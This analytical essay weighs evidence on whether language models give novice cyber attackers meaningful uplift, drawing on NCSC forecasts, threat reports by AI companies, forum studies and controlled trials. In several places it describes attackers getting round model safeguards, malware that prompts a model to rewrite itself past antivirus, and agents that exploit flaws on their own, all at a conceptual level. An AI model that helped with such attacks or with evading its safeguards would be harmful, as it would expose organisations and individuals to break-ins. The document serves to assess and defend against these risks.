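# Do large language models give meaningful uplift to novice cyber attackers?

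## What uplift means and what the UK government forecast

Large language models are AI systems that answer questions, write fluent prose in many languages and produce working computer code, all of which is useful to people who break into computers. The gain to these attackers is usually called "uplift". Security agencies, AI companies and academics disagree about whether it is greater for skilled attackers, who already have much of what they need, or for novices, who have little or no training in attacking computer systems.

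An attack on an organisation normally runs through several steps, which security specialists call the attack chain. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, which means researching the target to find a way in. They then get access, often by phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files) or with an exploit, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a flaw in software. The first compromised machine rarely holds everything the attacker wants, so they spread to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. Finally, they copy data out, which is called exfiltration, or do damage, for instance with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many crimes involve only the early steps, such as stealing one person's email account, which doesn't require lateral movement.

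There is no standard test for who counts as a novice. In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, used a broad category in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The report groups less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists (people who hack for a cause) under "novice cyber skills, limited resource", so the category includes both people who hack for a living and people who have barely started.

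Novices did damage long before language models. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes skill from ability with the example of "script kiddies", an insult for people who run attack tools that others wrote, with little understanding of what the tools do. As those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier thinks AI is now increasing that number dramatically, because most current systems, not only the best, can carry out attacks automatically with little prompting. He adds that they all do better when skilled people use them. Even if he is right about the systems, this doesn't establish how much further a given novice gets with one of them than with the older tools.

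How much uplift a novice gets depends heavily on whether they use a chatbot or an agent. A chatbot answers questions and leaves the person to act on the answers. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, read the results and choose the next step itself. A novice who gets good advice from a chatbot can still mistype a command, misread an error message or overlook the result that matters. An agent does this part of the work, which novices are worst at, so a finding that chatbots give little uplift is weak evidence that agents do too.

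### Putting a number on it

As a quantity, uplift is a difference between two chances, for the same person attempting the same task:

*uplift = chance of success with AI − chance of success with the web and existing tools*

People tend to forget that uplift depends on how the attacker would have done without AI. Someone who writes a phishing email with a chatbot and steals a password has succeeded with AI, but the chatbot provided uplift only if the same person would have failed, or failed more often, with a search engine and a downloaded phishing kit.

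When a target is poorly secured, attackers may already have a high chance of success without AI, so AI adds little. In October 2026, attackers got into refrigeration systems in French supermarkets and turned up the temperature, which thawed the food. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said it was not an AI attack and explained that the systems were out of date, connected directly to the internet and still using their default passwords (ABC News, *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says*, 2026).

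The size of the uplift also depends on what counts as success. As an invented example, suppose a novice has a 20% chance of getting into a network, a 2% chance of then spreading through it, and a 50% chance of getting valuable data out after that. The chance of completing the whole attack is 0.20 × 0.02 × 0.50, or 0.2%. If a language model raises the first figure to 50% and the last to 70%, but doesn't change the middle one, the chance of completing the attack rises to 0.7%. The uplift is thirty percentage points if the goal is to get in, and half a point if the goal is the complete attack. If a thousand such novices try, that half point still raises the expected number of complete attacks from two to seven.

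### Ability, volume and novelty

"AI helps hackers" can mean that AI lets a person do something they could not do before, such as produce a working exploit. This is the meaning that matters for novices, and the subtraction above is meant to capture it.

It can also mean that attacks become faster or more numerous. A gang that already writes convincing phishing emails may send fifty times as many without becoming any more capable. Or it can mean that AI produces techniques no attacker has used before. Writers on the subject often confuse these claims, usually by treating evidence of more attacks as evidence that beginners have become more capable.

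AI can make a novice more likely to succeed by increasing the number of attempts they make, even if it doesn't improve their ability. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent. If AI only lets a novice make a hundred attempts a week instead of ten, their chance of at least one success that week rises from about 10% to about 63%, while their chance per attempt stays at 1%. Researchers can legitimately measure either chance, but they have to state which one they are measuring.

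A newly discovered flaw also doesn't necessarily lead to a new kind of attack. In the same article, ABC News described two critical flaws, found with AI's help in the autumn of 2026, in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites depend on. The discovery was new, but taking over a web server through a flaw in its software is a very old technique.

### The forecast of January 2024

The NCSC's assessment of 24 January 2024 looked two years ahead. Its analysts draw on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources, so outsiders cannot trace a judgement back to its evidence. They express likelihood in set phrases such as "realistic possibility", "highly likely" and "almost certain", each of which stands for a fixed range on a government yardstick. They graded the size of an uplift with four labels that had no fixed ranges. In ascending order, these were minimal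 uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift, so "uplift" on its own means more than "moderate uplift".

The NCSC applied these labels to three groups of threat actors, its term for people or groups that carry out or attempt attacks.

| Stage of the attack | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Highly capable states |
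|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Uplift | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Phishing, other social engineering, passwords | Significant uplift (from low base) | Uplift | Uplift |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Moderate uplift (from low base) | Minimal uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift |
| Lateral movement | No uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

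The NCSC forecast more uplift in reconnaissance and phishing for novices than for the best state hackers. In phishing, a language model can write a convincing message and accompanying document without the spelling, grammar and translation mistakes that used to give scams away. Professionals already had other ways to avoid those mistakes. The NCSC describes the novices' uplift as "from low base", meaning that they can improve a great deal and still be far behind a state agency.

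The NCSC expected no uplift for novices in lateral movement. Its summary therefore described a lower barrier to "effective access and information gathering operations", which it expected to lead to more compromised devices and accounts. This amounts to a forecast of more break-ins, most of which would not reach far into a network. They could still lead to serious crime, because ransomware attackers need initial access and often get it through phishing.

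The row for tools is harder to accept. It gives novices moderate uplift, but organised crime groups and mid-ranking states only minimal uplift. Yet below the table, the NCSC wrote that developing malware and exploits would continue to rely on human expertise in the near term, so any limited uplift would "highly likely be restricted to existing threat actors that are already capable". If so, novices should get little or no uplift in this row, and no more than organised criminals.

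The phrase "from low base" may explain this too. A person who could write no malware and now produces something crude has improved more, relative to their starting point, than a professional who saves an afternoon, even if the crude malware worries nobody. Or the table may cover tools that novices obtain, while the text covers tools that people develop. The NCSC did expect capable groups to sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay, and its table includes a note about the middle group passing such tools down to novices. This second explanation seems more likely given what the NCSC wrote a year later, but the NCSC did not try to reconcile the two passages in the 2024 assessment.

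It matters which explanation is right because a novice who builds malware with a chatbot needs only the chatbot, while one who buys it still needs a skilled seller. Criminals were selling ready-made malware before language models existed, so the uplift for a buyer is only whatever the AI-made product adds to what was already for sale.

The NCSC also based all of its grades on the assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the period. It defined this loosely as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as artificial general intelligence. It wanted the assumption kept under review because a breakthrough could change the outlook for malware and for zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. The agency had expected a shortage of human expertise to limit who could benefit from AI in both areas.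 But models can get much better at hacking without anyone building a general intelligence, and the NCSC did not state how much ordinary progress it had allowed for.

The agency also left no good way to check its forecast afterwards. It wrote that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that threat actors had used AI effectively, but such a rise might also come from more criminals, slower patching or better conventional tools. Even if AI were the cause, nobody could tell from the total whether it had helped a thousand new novices or made a few professionals faster.

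### The horizon moves to 2027, then 2028

The NCSC's next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025. It has no table, so readers can't tell whether the agency had changed its ratings for novices, on lateral movement or anything else. It mentions novices in only one short passage. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to focus on getting around the safeguards on available models and on commercial AI tools for penetration testing (authorised break-ins that companies pay for to find their own weaknesses), then offer the results "as a service". Novices would gain from this, again "from a low base", in opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

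The novice's uplift now comes from the skilled middleman, who was less prominent in 2024. In the list of what novices gain, disruption has also replaced "access". The NCSC gave no reason for the change of wording, and it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from it.

The NCSC had changed its view of what attackers need. In 2024 it treated good training data as the main obstacle to more advanced uses of AI, which favoured states with large private collections of malware. By 2025 it expected only the most capable states to train models on such data, and was almost certain that most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. An attacker who uses a finished model does not need a collection of malware to train it. This should have raised the forecast for novices, but the NCSC did not publish a second table showing by how much.

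Most of the 2025 assessment is about software flaws. The NCSC was almost certain that AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws in systems whose owners had not installed the fix. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days. For undisclosed flaws, the NCSC expected the gains to go to skilled groups able to adapt or build their own AI. It considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before the end of the forecast period, and expected that skilled people would still have to be involved. This forecast is the most important one in the document for novices, although it does not mention them, because a beginner cannot carry out an attack that needs an expert to supervise the AI.

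The assumption of no breakthrough had disappeared too. Instead the NCSC warned its readers that "technical surprise is likely".

In autumn 2026 the NCSC extended its forecast to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and in its Annual Review, published on 3 November. Its language was more confident than before. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reported that the agency thought it highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states would be using AI routinely.

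These forecasts are about states and serious crime, and neither considers novices separately. The Review's most relevant judgement, as Constantin reports it, is that AI will almost certainly act as a force multiplier for skill. Taken literally, this favours people who already have some skill, though a slogan is weak evidence. Horne's judgement in a speech earlier in 2026 points the other way. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports him saying that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. Beginners have the best chance with known flaws because somebody else has already done the hard work of finding them.

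The rest of the Review is mainly about the volume of attacks. In its chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects hostile actors to work faster, more efficiently and at greater scale, but does not expect their goals to change fundamentally. ABC News reported the related judgement that AI is more likely to enhance existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. The NCSC's view on novelty has hardly changed since January 2024, when it also expected the threat to come from improved versions of existing methods.

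The Review's incident figures are limited evidence about novices. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, Constantin wrote. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, all used by both beginners and professionals: an attack on an application open to the internet, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote service. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported some evidence against the more alarming forecasts. Software companies were finding and fixing flaws at a startling rate, with more than a thousand fixed in a single month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. This had so far meant more work for defenders, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise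 in exploitation.

A month later the NCSC raised its estimate of what the models themselves can do. On 1 December 2026 it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a blog post about a test by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that evaluates AI models. Two models had solved the institute's hardest cyber range, a mock network for practising attacks, and the institute had not planted any flaws for them to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

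In 2024, the NCSC expected the kind of work needed to solve such a range to remain with human experts. The low grades for tools and lateral movement depended on that expectation, so the 2024 table is now a poor guide to what a novice could do with the best models. A novice would still need access to such a model and a way to make it produce what they ask for.

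## What AI companies found when attackers used their models

The companies that run language models can read what attackers type into them, whereas the NCSC had to predict how attackers would use the models. The companies began publishing what they found on 14 February 2024, three weeks after the NCSC's first forecast, when OpenAI and Microsoft exposed five state-linked groups that had been using OpenAI's services. Two were Chinese, and the others were from Russia, Iran and North Korea.

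Their requests were mostly routine. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reports that they wanted to look up public information, translate text, find coding errors and get help with basic programming. The Russian group, which belongs to a military intelligence unit, researched satellite communications and radar imaging. The North Korean group looked for defence experts and drafted text that was probably meant for phishing. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) adds that the Iranian group generated an email to lure prominent feminists to a website it had built. One of the Chinese groups asked for code that looked malicious, and the model refused. Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models and no particularly novel techniques.

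OpenAI concluded that GPT-4, its best model at the time, offered attackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could already do with public tools that don't use AI. This comparison makes it a claim about uplift in the strict sense. But OpenAI based the conclusion on earlier tests with outside security experts, and wrote only that the five groups' activity was "consistent" with those tests. Nobody measured how the groups would have done without GPT-4.

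The finding provides very little evidence about novices, partly because of how the companies found these users. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state groups and 50 ransomware gangs. It started with infrastructure it already knew belonged to such groups, then passed what it found to OpenAI, so its search would not have picked up a beginner trying out a first phishing kit.

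The value of the same help also depends on what the attacker can already do. A military intelligence unit has its own programmers and translators, so a model that fixes a short script saves it perhaps an hour. Someone who can't program may have no working script without the model. A small gain for a state therefore doesn't rule out a large gain for a beginner, though it doesn't show that there is one.

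### Google's judgement from 2025 to 2026

Google's Threat Intelligence Group tracks attackers across the internet and investigates misuse of Gemini, Google's language model. Google's series of these reports began in January 2025 with *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which has chapters on government-backed groups from Iran, China, North Korea and Russia, and on propaganda operations linked to three of those countries, but none on low-skilled criminals.

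In the passage that Computer Weekly quoted, Google wrote that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be" and that attackers were not developing novel capabilities. It compared the value of AI for skilled attackers to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two toolkits that professionals have used for years. For less skilled attackers, it described AI as "a learning and productivity tool" that helped them develop tools faster and adopt existing techniques. This is consistent with real uplift among novices, since they may not have been able to use those techniques before.

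By November 2025 Google thought attackers were using AI for more than productivity gains. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described five malware families that used AI in new ways, most by querying a language model while running. Google had seen three of the five in real operations. One of these three, PROMPTSTEAL, belonged to APT28, the Russian military group that Microsoft had written about in 2024 under another name.

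In the same report, Google made its most direct claim about beginners, that a maturing underground market in AI tools was "lowering the barrier to entry for less sophisticated actors". The evidence was advertisements on English- and Russian-language criminal forums, where almost every notable tool promised help with phishing. Google also noted that the pricing and many of the advertised capabilities resembled those of conventional criminal tools. Advertisements are poor evidence of how much the AI adds for a novice who buys the tool. Three months later, Google found that Xanthorox, a service sold as an independent model, actually relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed.

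That detail comes from Google's February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which was more cautious than the November report. Google had not yet seen state groups or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities". It did describe one case that comes close to a novice, involving HONESTCUE, malware that uses Gemini to write the code for its next stage. Google suspected that a single developer or a small group with "a modicum of technical expertise" was behind it, partly because they tested it through the chat service Discord. The malware was probably still a proof of concept, and Google did not link it to any known campaign.

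Over the rest of 2026 the reports became much more alarming, though mainly about speed and automation. In April, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) still described attacks that typically had a human in the loop. In September, Google reported that a criminal group called TeamPCP had used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. SecurityWeek covered Google's warning in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). TeamPCP, though lesser-resourced, is skilled. It writes its own malware and had been compromising widely used software repositories since March.

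Google published its latest report on 16 November 2026. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believe they found the first attack that AI ran from start to finish with no human involved. Russian-speaking attackers had a system of several agents that studied newly published software fixes, worked out which flaws those fixes closed, and wrote and used exploits for them. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

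Google expects other attackers to use such frameworks because of their "low barrier to entry". This is a much stronger assessment than "not yet the game-changer", and if an agent can run the whole attack, the operator's lack of skill matters much less. However, Google did not state how skilled these operators were, and the people who assembled the system may have been highly skilled. The attack shows that the work can be automated, which is necessary for large uplift to novices, but it does not show that novices received such uplift.

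Otto also reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of a 21 October fix for two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated. We don't know who made them, but it seems that many people could get a model to produce something resembling an exploit and either could not make it work or could not tell that it was broken.

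### A ransomware seller who depended on Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the best-known case of an individual with little skill. Its August 2025 threat intelligence report describes a UK-based criminal who used Claude to develop several versions of a ransomware product, then advertised them on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200.

Anthropic's evidence that the seller lacked skill came from the seller's conversations with Claude. The seller appeared unable to write or fix the central parts of the product without Claude, including the encryption, the features that hid it from security software and the code that worked with Windows internals. Anthropic described the dependence as seemingly complete. If that is right, the seller almost certainly could not have built the same product alone, and the uplift was large.

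However, transcripts don't always show whether a person who asks an assistant to do everything is incapable or only lazy. A novice who wanted to extort people could also already get ransomware, because gangs had for years rented finished products to partners in return for a share of the ransom. Claude's contribution seems to have been to enable this person to become a supplier.

Anthropic showed that the seller had built the ransomware and put it up for sale, but did not identify a victim whose files it had locked or establish how well it worked against a defended network. The case is good evidence of uplift in making malware, which the NCSC had expected in 2024 to be limited to people who were already capable, but much weaker evidence of uplift in doing damage.

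### The 832 banned accounts

A single case can't show whether such people are common. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic published in June 2026, is closer to a survey. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

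They then gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points reflect the person, including their intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more reflect how far the model could enable the harm the person asked for, with extra points for using Claude through software that can automate actions. The last 30 reflect actual or potential impact.

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About two thirds of all accounts (560) sought help with developing malware, while 6.5% (54) used Claude for lateral movement. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique distinguished the riskier accounts as clearly.

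The finding most relevant to novices is the correlation Guru and colleagues report between technical skill and the rest of the score, which was 0.28. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). They conclude that the people who get the most uplift from AI are not necessarily the more sophisticated ones. They also report that more low- and mid-skilled people were using Claude in live operations by the second half of the year, but give no number for this group.

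I don't think the study is strong enough evidence to conclude that skill barely affects how dangerous an AI user is, though that would be a striking result about novices if true. The first problem is the choice of accounts.

Anthropic studied only banned accounts whose activity it could describe in enough detail. If it notices accounts only when the user is plainly an expert or the activity is plainly dangerous, the only beginners in the data would be the dangerous ones. Skill and risk would then look only weakly related among these 832 accounts, even if they were strongly related among everyone who tries to hack with Claude.

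The skill grades are uncertain too. Claude assigned them based on each person's prompts and tools, and it is hard to tell how much of the expertise is the user's when a model has written most of the code. Errors in the grades would tend to pull the correlation towards zero.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33.5% to 56.1%. They point out that the requests also changed, with attempts to list the accounts on a victim's system rising by 8.9%, automated data theft rising by 6.2%, and requests in the category that includes malware development falling by 12%. But better detection of activity inside victims' networks would produce the same shift.

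Even with perfect data, the score would measure risk rather than uplift, because the study has no record of what these people could have done without Claude. The trial by the research organisation RAND does have a comparison group for this. The 6.5% figure fits the NCSC's 2024 forecast of no uplift for novices in lateral movement, but perhaps few of these users got far enough into a network to need help with it.

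The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025, not to a beginner. The campaign broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did. It differed from them in the software it had built around Claude, which let the model carry out much of the operation while people set the direction and controlled the final theft of data. Guru and colleagues forecast that low-skilled attackers will be able to build and run such systems too.

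### The charge of hype

Some security researchers think the companies exaggerate. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, criticised Google's account of PROMPTFLUX, one of the five malware families in its November 2025 report. The malware was supposed to prompt Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus programs would miss it. Hutchins objected on LinkedIn that whoever wrote the prompt had assumed Gemini could write code that evades antivirus software, and that nothing ensured the new code would work.

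Google had already conceded much of this in its report. It called PROMPTFLUX experimental, noted that the developer had switched off the self-rewriting function, and said that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device. Google and Hutchins largely agree on the facts but disagree about whether a broken prototype deserves a warning. Google argues that prototypes are early signs of what attackers will do later. The automated attack of November 2026 makes that argument look stronger, although it supports the general warning and not the specific one about PROMPTFLUX.

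Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, has made a different complaint about Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign. The report included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders use to check their own networks, so outsiders could not test its account. Anthropic says it shares such indicators with partners in government and industry, which helps those partners protect themselves but doesn't let independent critics check the claims.

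Beaumont and Hutchins were harsher about *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at MIT's Sloan business school and the security company Safe Security. It claimed that about 80% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks had used AI. Beaumont, who monitors many ransomware gangs, wrote that the paper attributed AI use to almost all the major ones without evidence. MIT Sloan took the paper down. Michael Siegel, a co-author, replied that the team was revising it. He maintained that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that somebody needed to measure it.

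That episode discredits one statistic but not the companies' records, which rest on activity they could observe. The companies' commercial motives are also more mixed than critics sometimes suggest. Google sells security services, so frightening reports may bring it customers. But an AI company also has reason to reassure the public that its product gives criminals little help, as OpenAI did in 2024.

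### What criminals write on their own forums

Researchers can avoid both motives by reading what criminals tell each other. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collects posts from underground forums in a database called CrimeBB and shares it with other academics. These forums suit the question because beginners use them to ask for help, buy tools and complain when things don't work.

Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas used this material in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how the forums' users had adopted AI. They found little sign that chatbots and coding assistants had turned unskilled people into capable hackers. The tools were more useful to people who could already program. AI had made more of a difference in spam, fake social media accounts and similar schemes, which criminals had largely automated already.

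This fits an older finding. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), Collier and colleagues reported that much of the criminal economy runs on rented services, which a few people do the tedious work of maintaining for customers who need hardly any skill. A novice who can pay a small fee to knock a website offline gains little from a chatbot that explains how to do it.

Forum posts could understate uplift, since successful criminals may keep quiet and a beginner whose agent does all the work has less reason to ask strangers for help. The study also predates the attacks of autumn 2026, so its results apply mainly to chatbots and early coding assistants. For those tools, it is the best evidence against large uplift from a source other than companies with a commercial interest.

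## Experiments that measured what AI adds to an attacker's skill

Company records and forum posts don't show how attackers would have done without a model. To measure that, researchers have to give people a hacking task and compare how they do with and without one. Such trials are rare, and they take months to run, so the models are usually out of date before the results appear.

In an early experiment, Meta tested how much Llama 3 405B, its largest model at the time, helped 62 of its employees carry out cyberattacks (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). Half were experts in offensive security. The other half were called "novices" but had technical backgrounds, so they knew far more about computers than most beginners, though they had no security expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour attacking a practice system on the training site Hack The Box without a language model,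 then an hour attacking a different system of similar difficulty with access to Llama as a chatbot. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from reconnaissance to gaining higher privileges on the machine.

No novice finished either challenge, but those with Llama completed 22% more phases than those without it and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts with Llama completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance variation between people could easily have produced them.

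Everyone did the unassisted hour first, so the trial can't separate the effect of Llama's help from the effect of practice. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention two problems that would have made Llama look worse. Some second sessions ran into scheduled meetings, and some volunteers waited for long answers to finish when they would normally have interrupted. The researchers concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent". That fairly describes the data, but results varied so much between people that the trial could only have detected a large effect.

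### RAND's randomised trial

RAND ran a stronger trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). RAND randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI, so practice can't explain a difference between the groups. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions that led them through a complete attack. The models, all used as chatbots, included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

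On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among more technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The uplift in completion rates was generally not statistically significant at any skill level.

An 18-point gain sounds large, so it is worth working out how it could be a fluke. As an illustration, suppose the 157 people formed four equal groups of about 39 (novices and technical participants, each with and without AI). Suppose also that 8 of the 39 novices without AI finished the easiest chain, and 15 of the 39 with AI. These counts are invented to give a difference of 18 points. The standard error, which measures how far the difference would typically stray by chance, is then:

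*√(0.205 × 0.795 / 39 + 0.385 × 0.615 / 39) ≈ 0.101, or about 10 points*

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, here from about −2 to +38 points. The data are consistent with a chatbot that made no difference or one that almost tripled the novices' success rate.

AI may therefore have had an effect even though the result was not significant. If AI raised completion from 21% to 38%, a trial with groups of 39 would reach significance only about 40% of the time. An 80% chance would require about 100 people in each group. With the same invented group sizes, the margin of error on the 13-point gap between novices and technical participants would be about plus or minus 30 points. RAND is right to call this "limited evidence" that novices gain more.

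On the harder chains, the true success rate could be as high as 7% even if none of 39 people finish. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 didn't make most novices capable of a difficult attack, but it couldn't have detected a small rise, such as from 0.2% to 0.7%.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and thinks the AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Meta's novices had shown a similar pattern. The phases they finished faster with Llama would not have taken them much longer without it. If motivation is a large part of the effect, chatbots may matter most to people who would otherwise give up in the first hour. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

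Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences weren't significant either, and they are harder to interpret than the completion rates because they leave out everyone who failed. AI may have helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have failed, which would make the novices who finished with AI a different mix of people from those who finished without it.

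Safeguards also hindered participants. Of those with AI, half met at least one refusal and one in five had to follow up three or more times. A model that never refused might have given more uplift.

### Reverse engineering

AI has helped novices much more clearly with one part of the work, reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from the finished file, without its source code. Attackers use reverse engineering to look for flaws, and defenders use it to study malware.

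Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, gave 24 novices and 24 experts two small programs to analyse. Each participant had AI help on one program, chosen at random, and none on the other. Participants then explained in writing how to get at a secret file, and the researchers marked the explanations out of eight. The main measure was marks per minute of work. Novices averaged 0.04 without AI and 0.07 with it, a rise of 98% based on the unrounded averages (p = 0.03, meaning that if AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time). The experts' average barely changed.

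This trial was smaller than RAND's but more likely to detect an effect. Each person worked both with and without AI, and partial understanding earned marks, whereas someone who completes most of an attack chain still counts as a failure. The tasks also suited the models, because three of the eight marks on one program, and two on the other, were for naming standard algorithms, which language models recognise almost instantly. The models were less reliable at finding vulnerabilities, where their invented answers sometimes misled even the experts.

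The novices in this trial also had some experience, averaging two years of reverse engineering, and the researchers recruited people who had already used language models for it. The trial shows that AI can speed up a junior analyst, but it doesn't show that someone who has never used a decompiler (a tool that turns a finished program back into readable code) would gain as much.

### Phishing

The NCSC expected novices to gain most in phishing. Researchers can test phishing on real people relatively easily by counting who clicks, but Meta tested it only on victims simulated by a language model.

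In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received a generic email, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails that human experts tailored to the recipient, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote alone, and 56% when a person could correct the AI's work.

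IBM had found in 2023 that a phishing email written by people did slightly better than one written by ChatGPT. At a healthcare company, 14% of employees clicked on the email by IBM's professional social engineers and 11% clicked on ChatGPT's. The professionals' email took about 16 hours to prepare, while ChatGPT's took five minutes.

The two trials differ in several ways that could explain this. IBM used an earlier model and sent staff at work a message written for the whole group. Heiding's system looked up each recipient on the web and wrote to them individually, and the recipients had volunteered for a study. His groups had only about 25 people each, so the true rates for AI and experts could differ by twenty points in either direction even though the two tied in the trial.

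Neither trial tested novices. Both compared AI with professionals, but a novice's uplift depends on how AI compares with what they would have sent without it, which is probably closer to the generic message. If so, Heiding's results suggest a gain of about 40 percentage points for a novice and almost none for an expert. The novice's figure is probably too high, since a patient beginner could look up the recipient with a search engine. Even so, the gap between novice and expert shows why IBM's result, which people often cite as evidence that AI phishing is overrated, is compatible with large uplift for beginners.

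Two tests from 2025 add limited evidence. Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, reported that its AI system was 31% less effective at phishing than its human experts in 2023 but 24% more effective by March 2025. Reuters journalists, who were not hackers, had chatbots write phishing emails and sent them to 108 older volunteers, about 11% of whom clicked. The Reuters test shows that amateurs can get usable phishing emails from a chatbot, but it doesn't measure uplift because the journalists sent no emails written without AI for comparison.

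### From chatbots to agents

The hacking trials above tested chatbots. The best-known early claim that an agent could carry out attacks itself came in April 2024, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Richard Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a terminal, web access and the public descriptions of 15 known flaws. It exploited 87% of the flaws with the descriptions and 7% without them.

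The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that GPT-4 might have been applying exploits that were already published. Fang and colleagues had pointed out that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was unlikely to have memorised those. But it could still have found exploits on the web. The objection matters for uplift because a novice with a search engine can find a published exploit too. If Rohlf was right, the agent only helped by getting the exploit to run, though many beginners fail at that step.

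Fang's team withheld its prompts and test set on ethical grounds, as Wan and colleagues noted, so outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment. Agents did much worse in other tests. When Meta ran Llama 3 as an agent 85 times against a Windows server with known flaws, every attempt to use an exploit failed, although Meta had not tried more advanced prompting. In 2025, several members of Fang's team helped release CVE-Bench, a public set of 40 serious flaws in web applications, and the best agent exploited 13% of them. The 87% figure was probably a poor guide to how well agents at the time could exploit flaws in general.

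The models of 2026 are far better. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from RAND's trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people stepped in only when a process hung. In the original trial, people with chatbots had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

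Despite the title, no novices took part. RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, knowing that every challenge had a solution. A beginner might give up on a run that was about to succeed, or fail to notice that it had stalled. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some people would find even installing Claude Code daunting, but point out that a chatbot can help with that.

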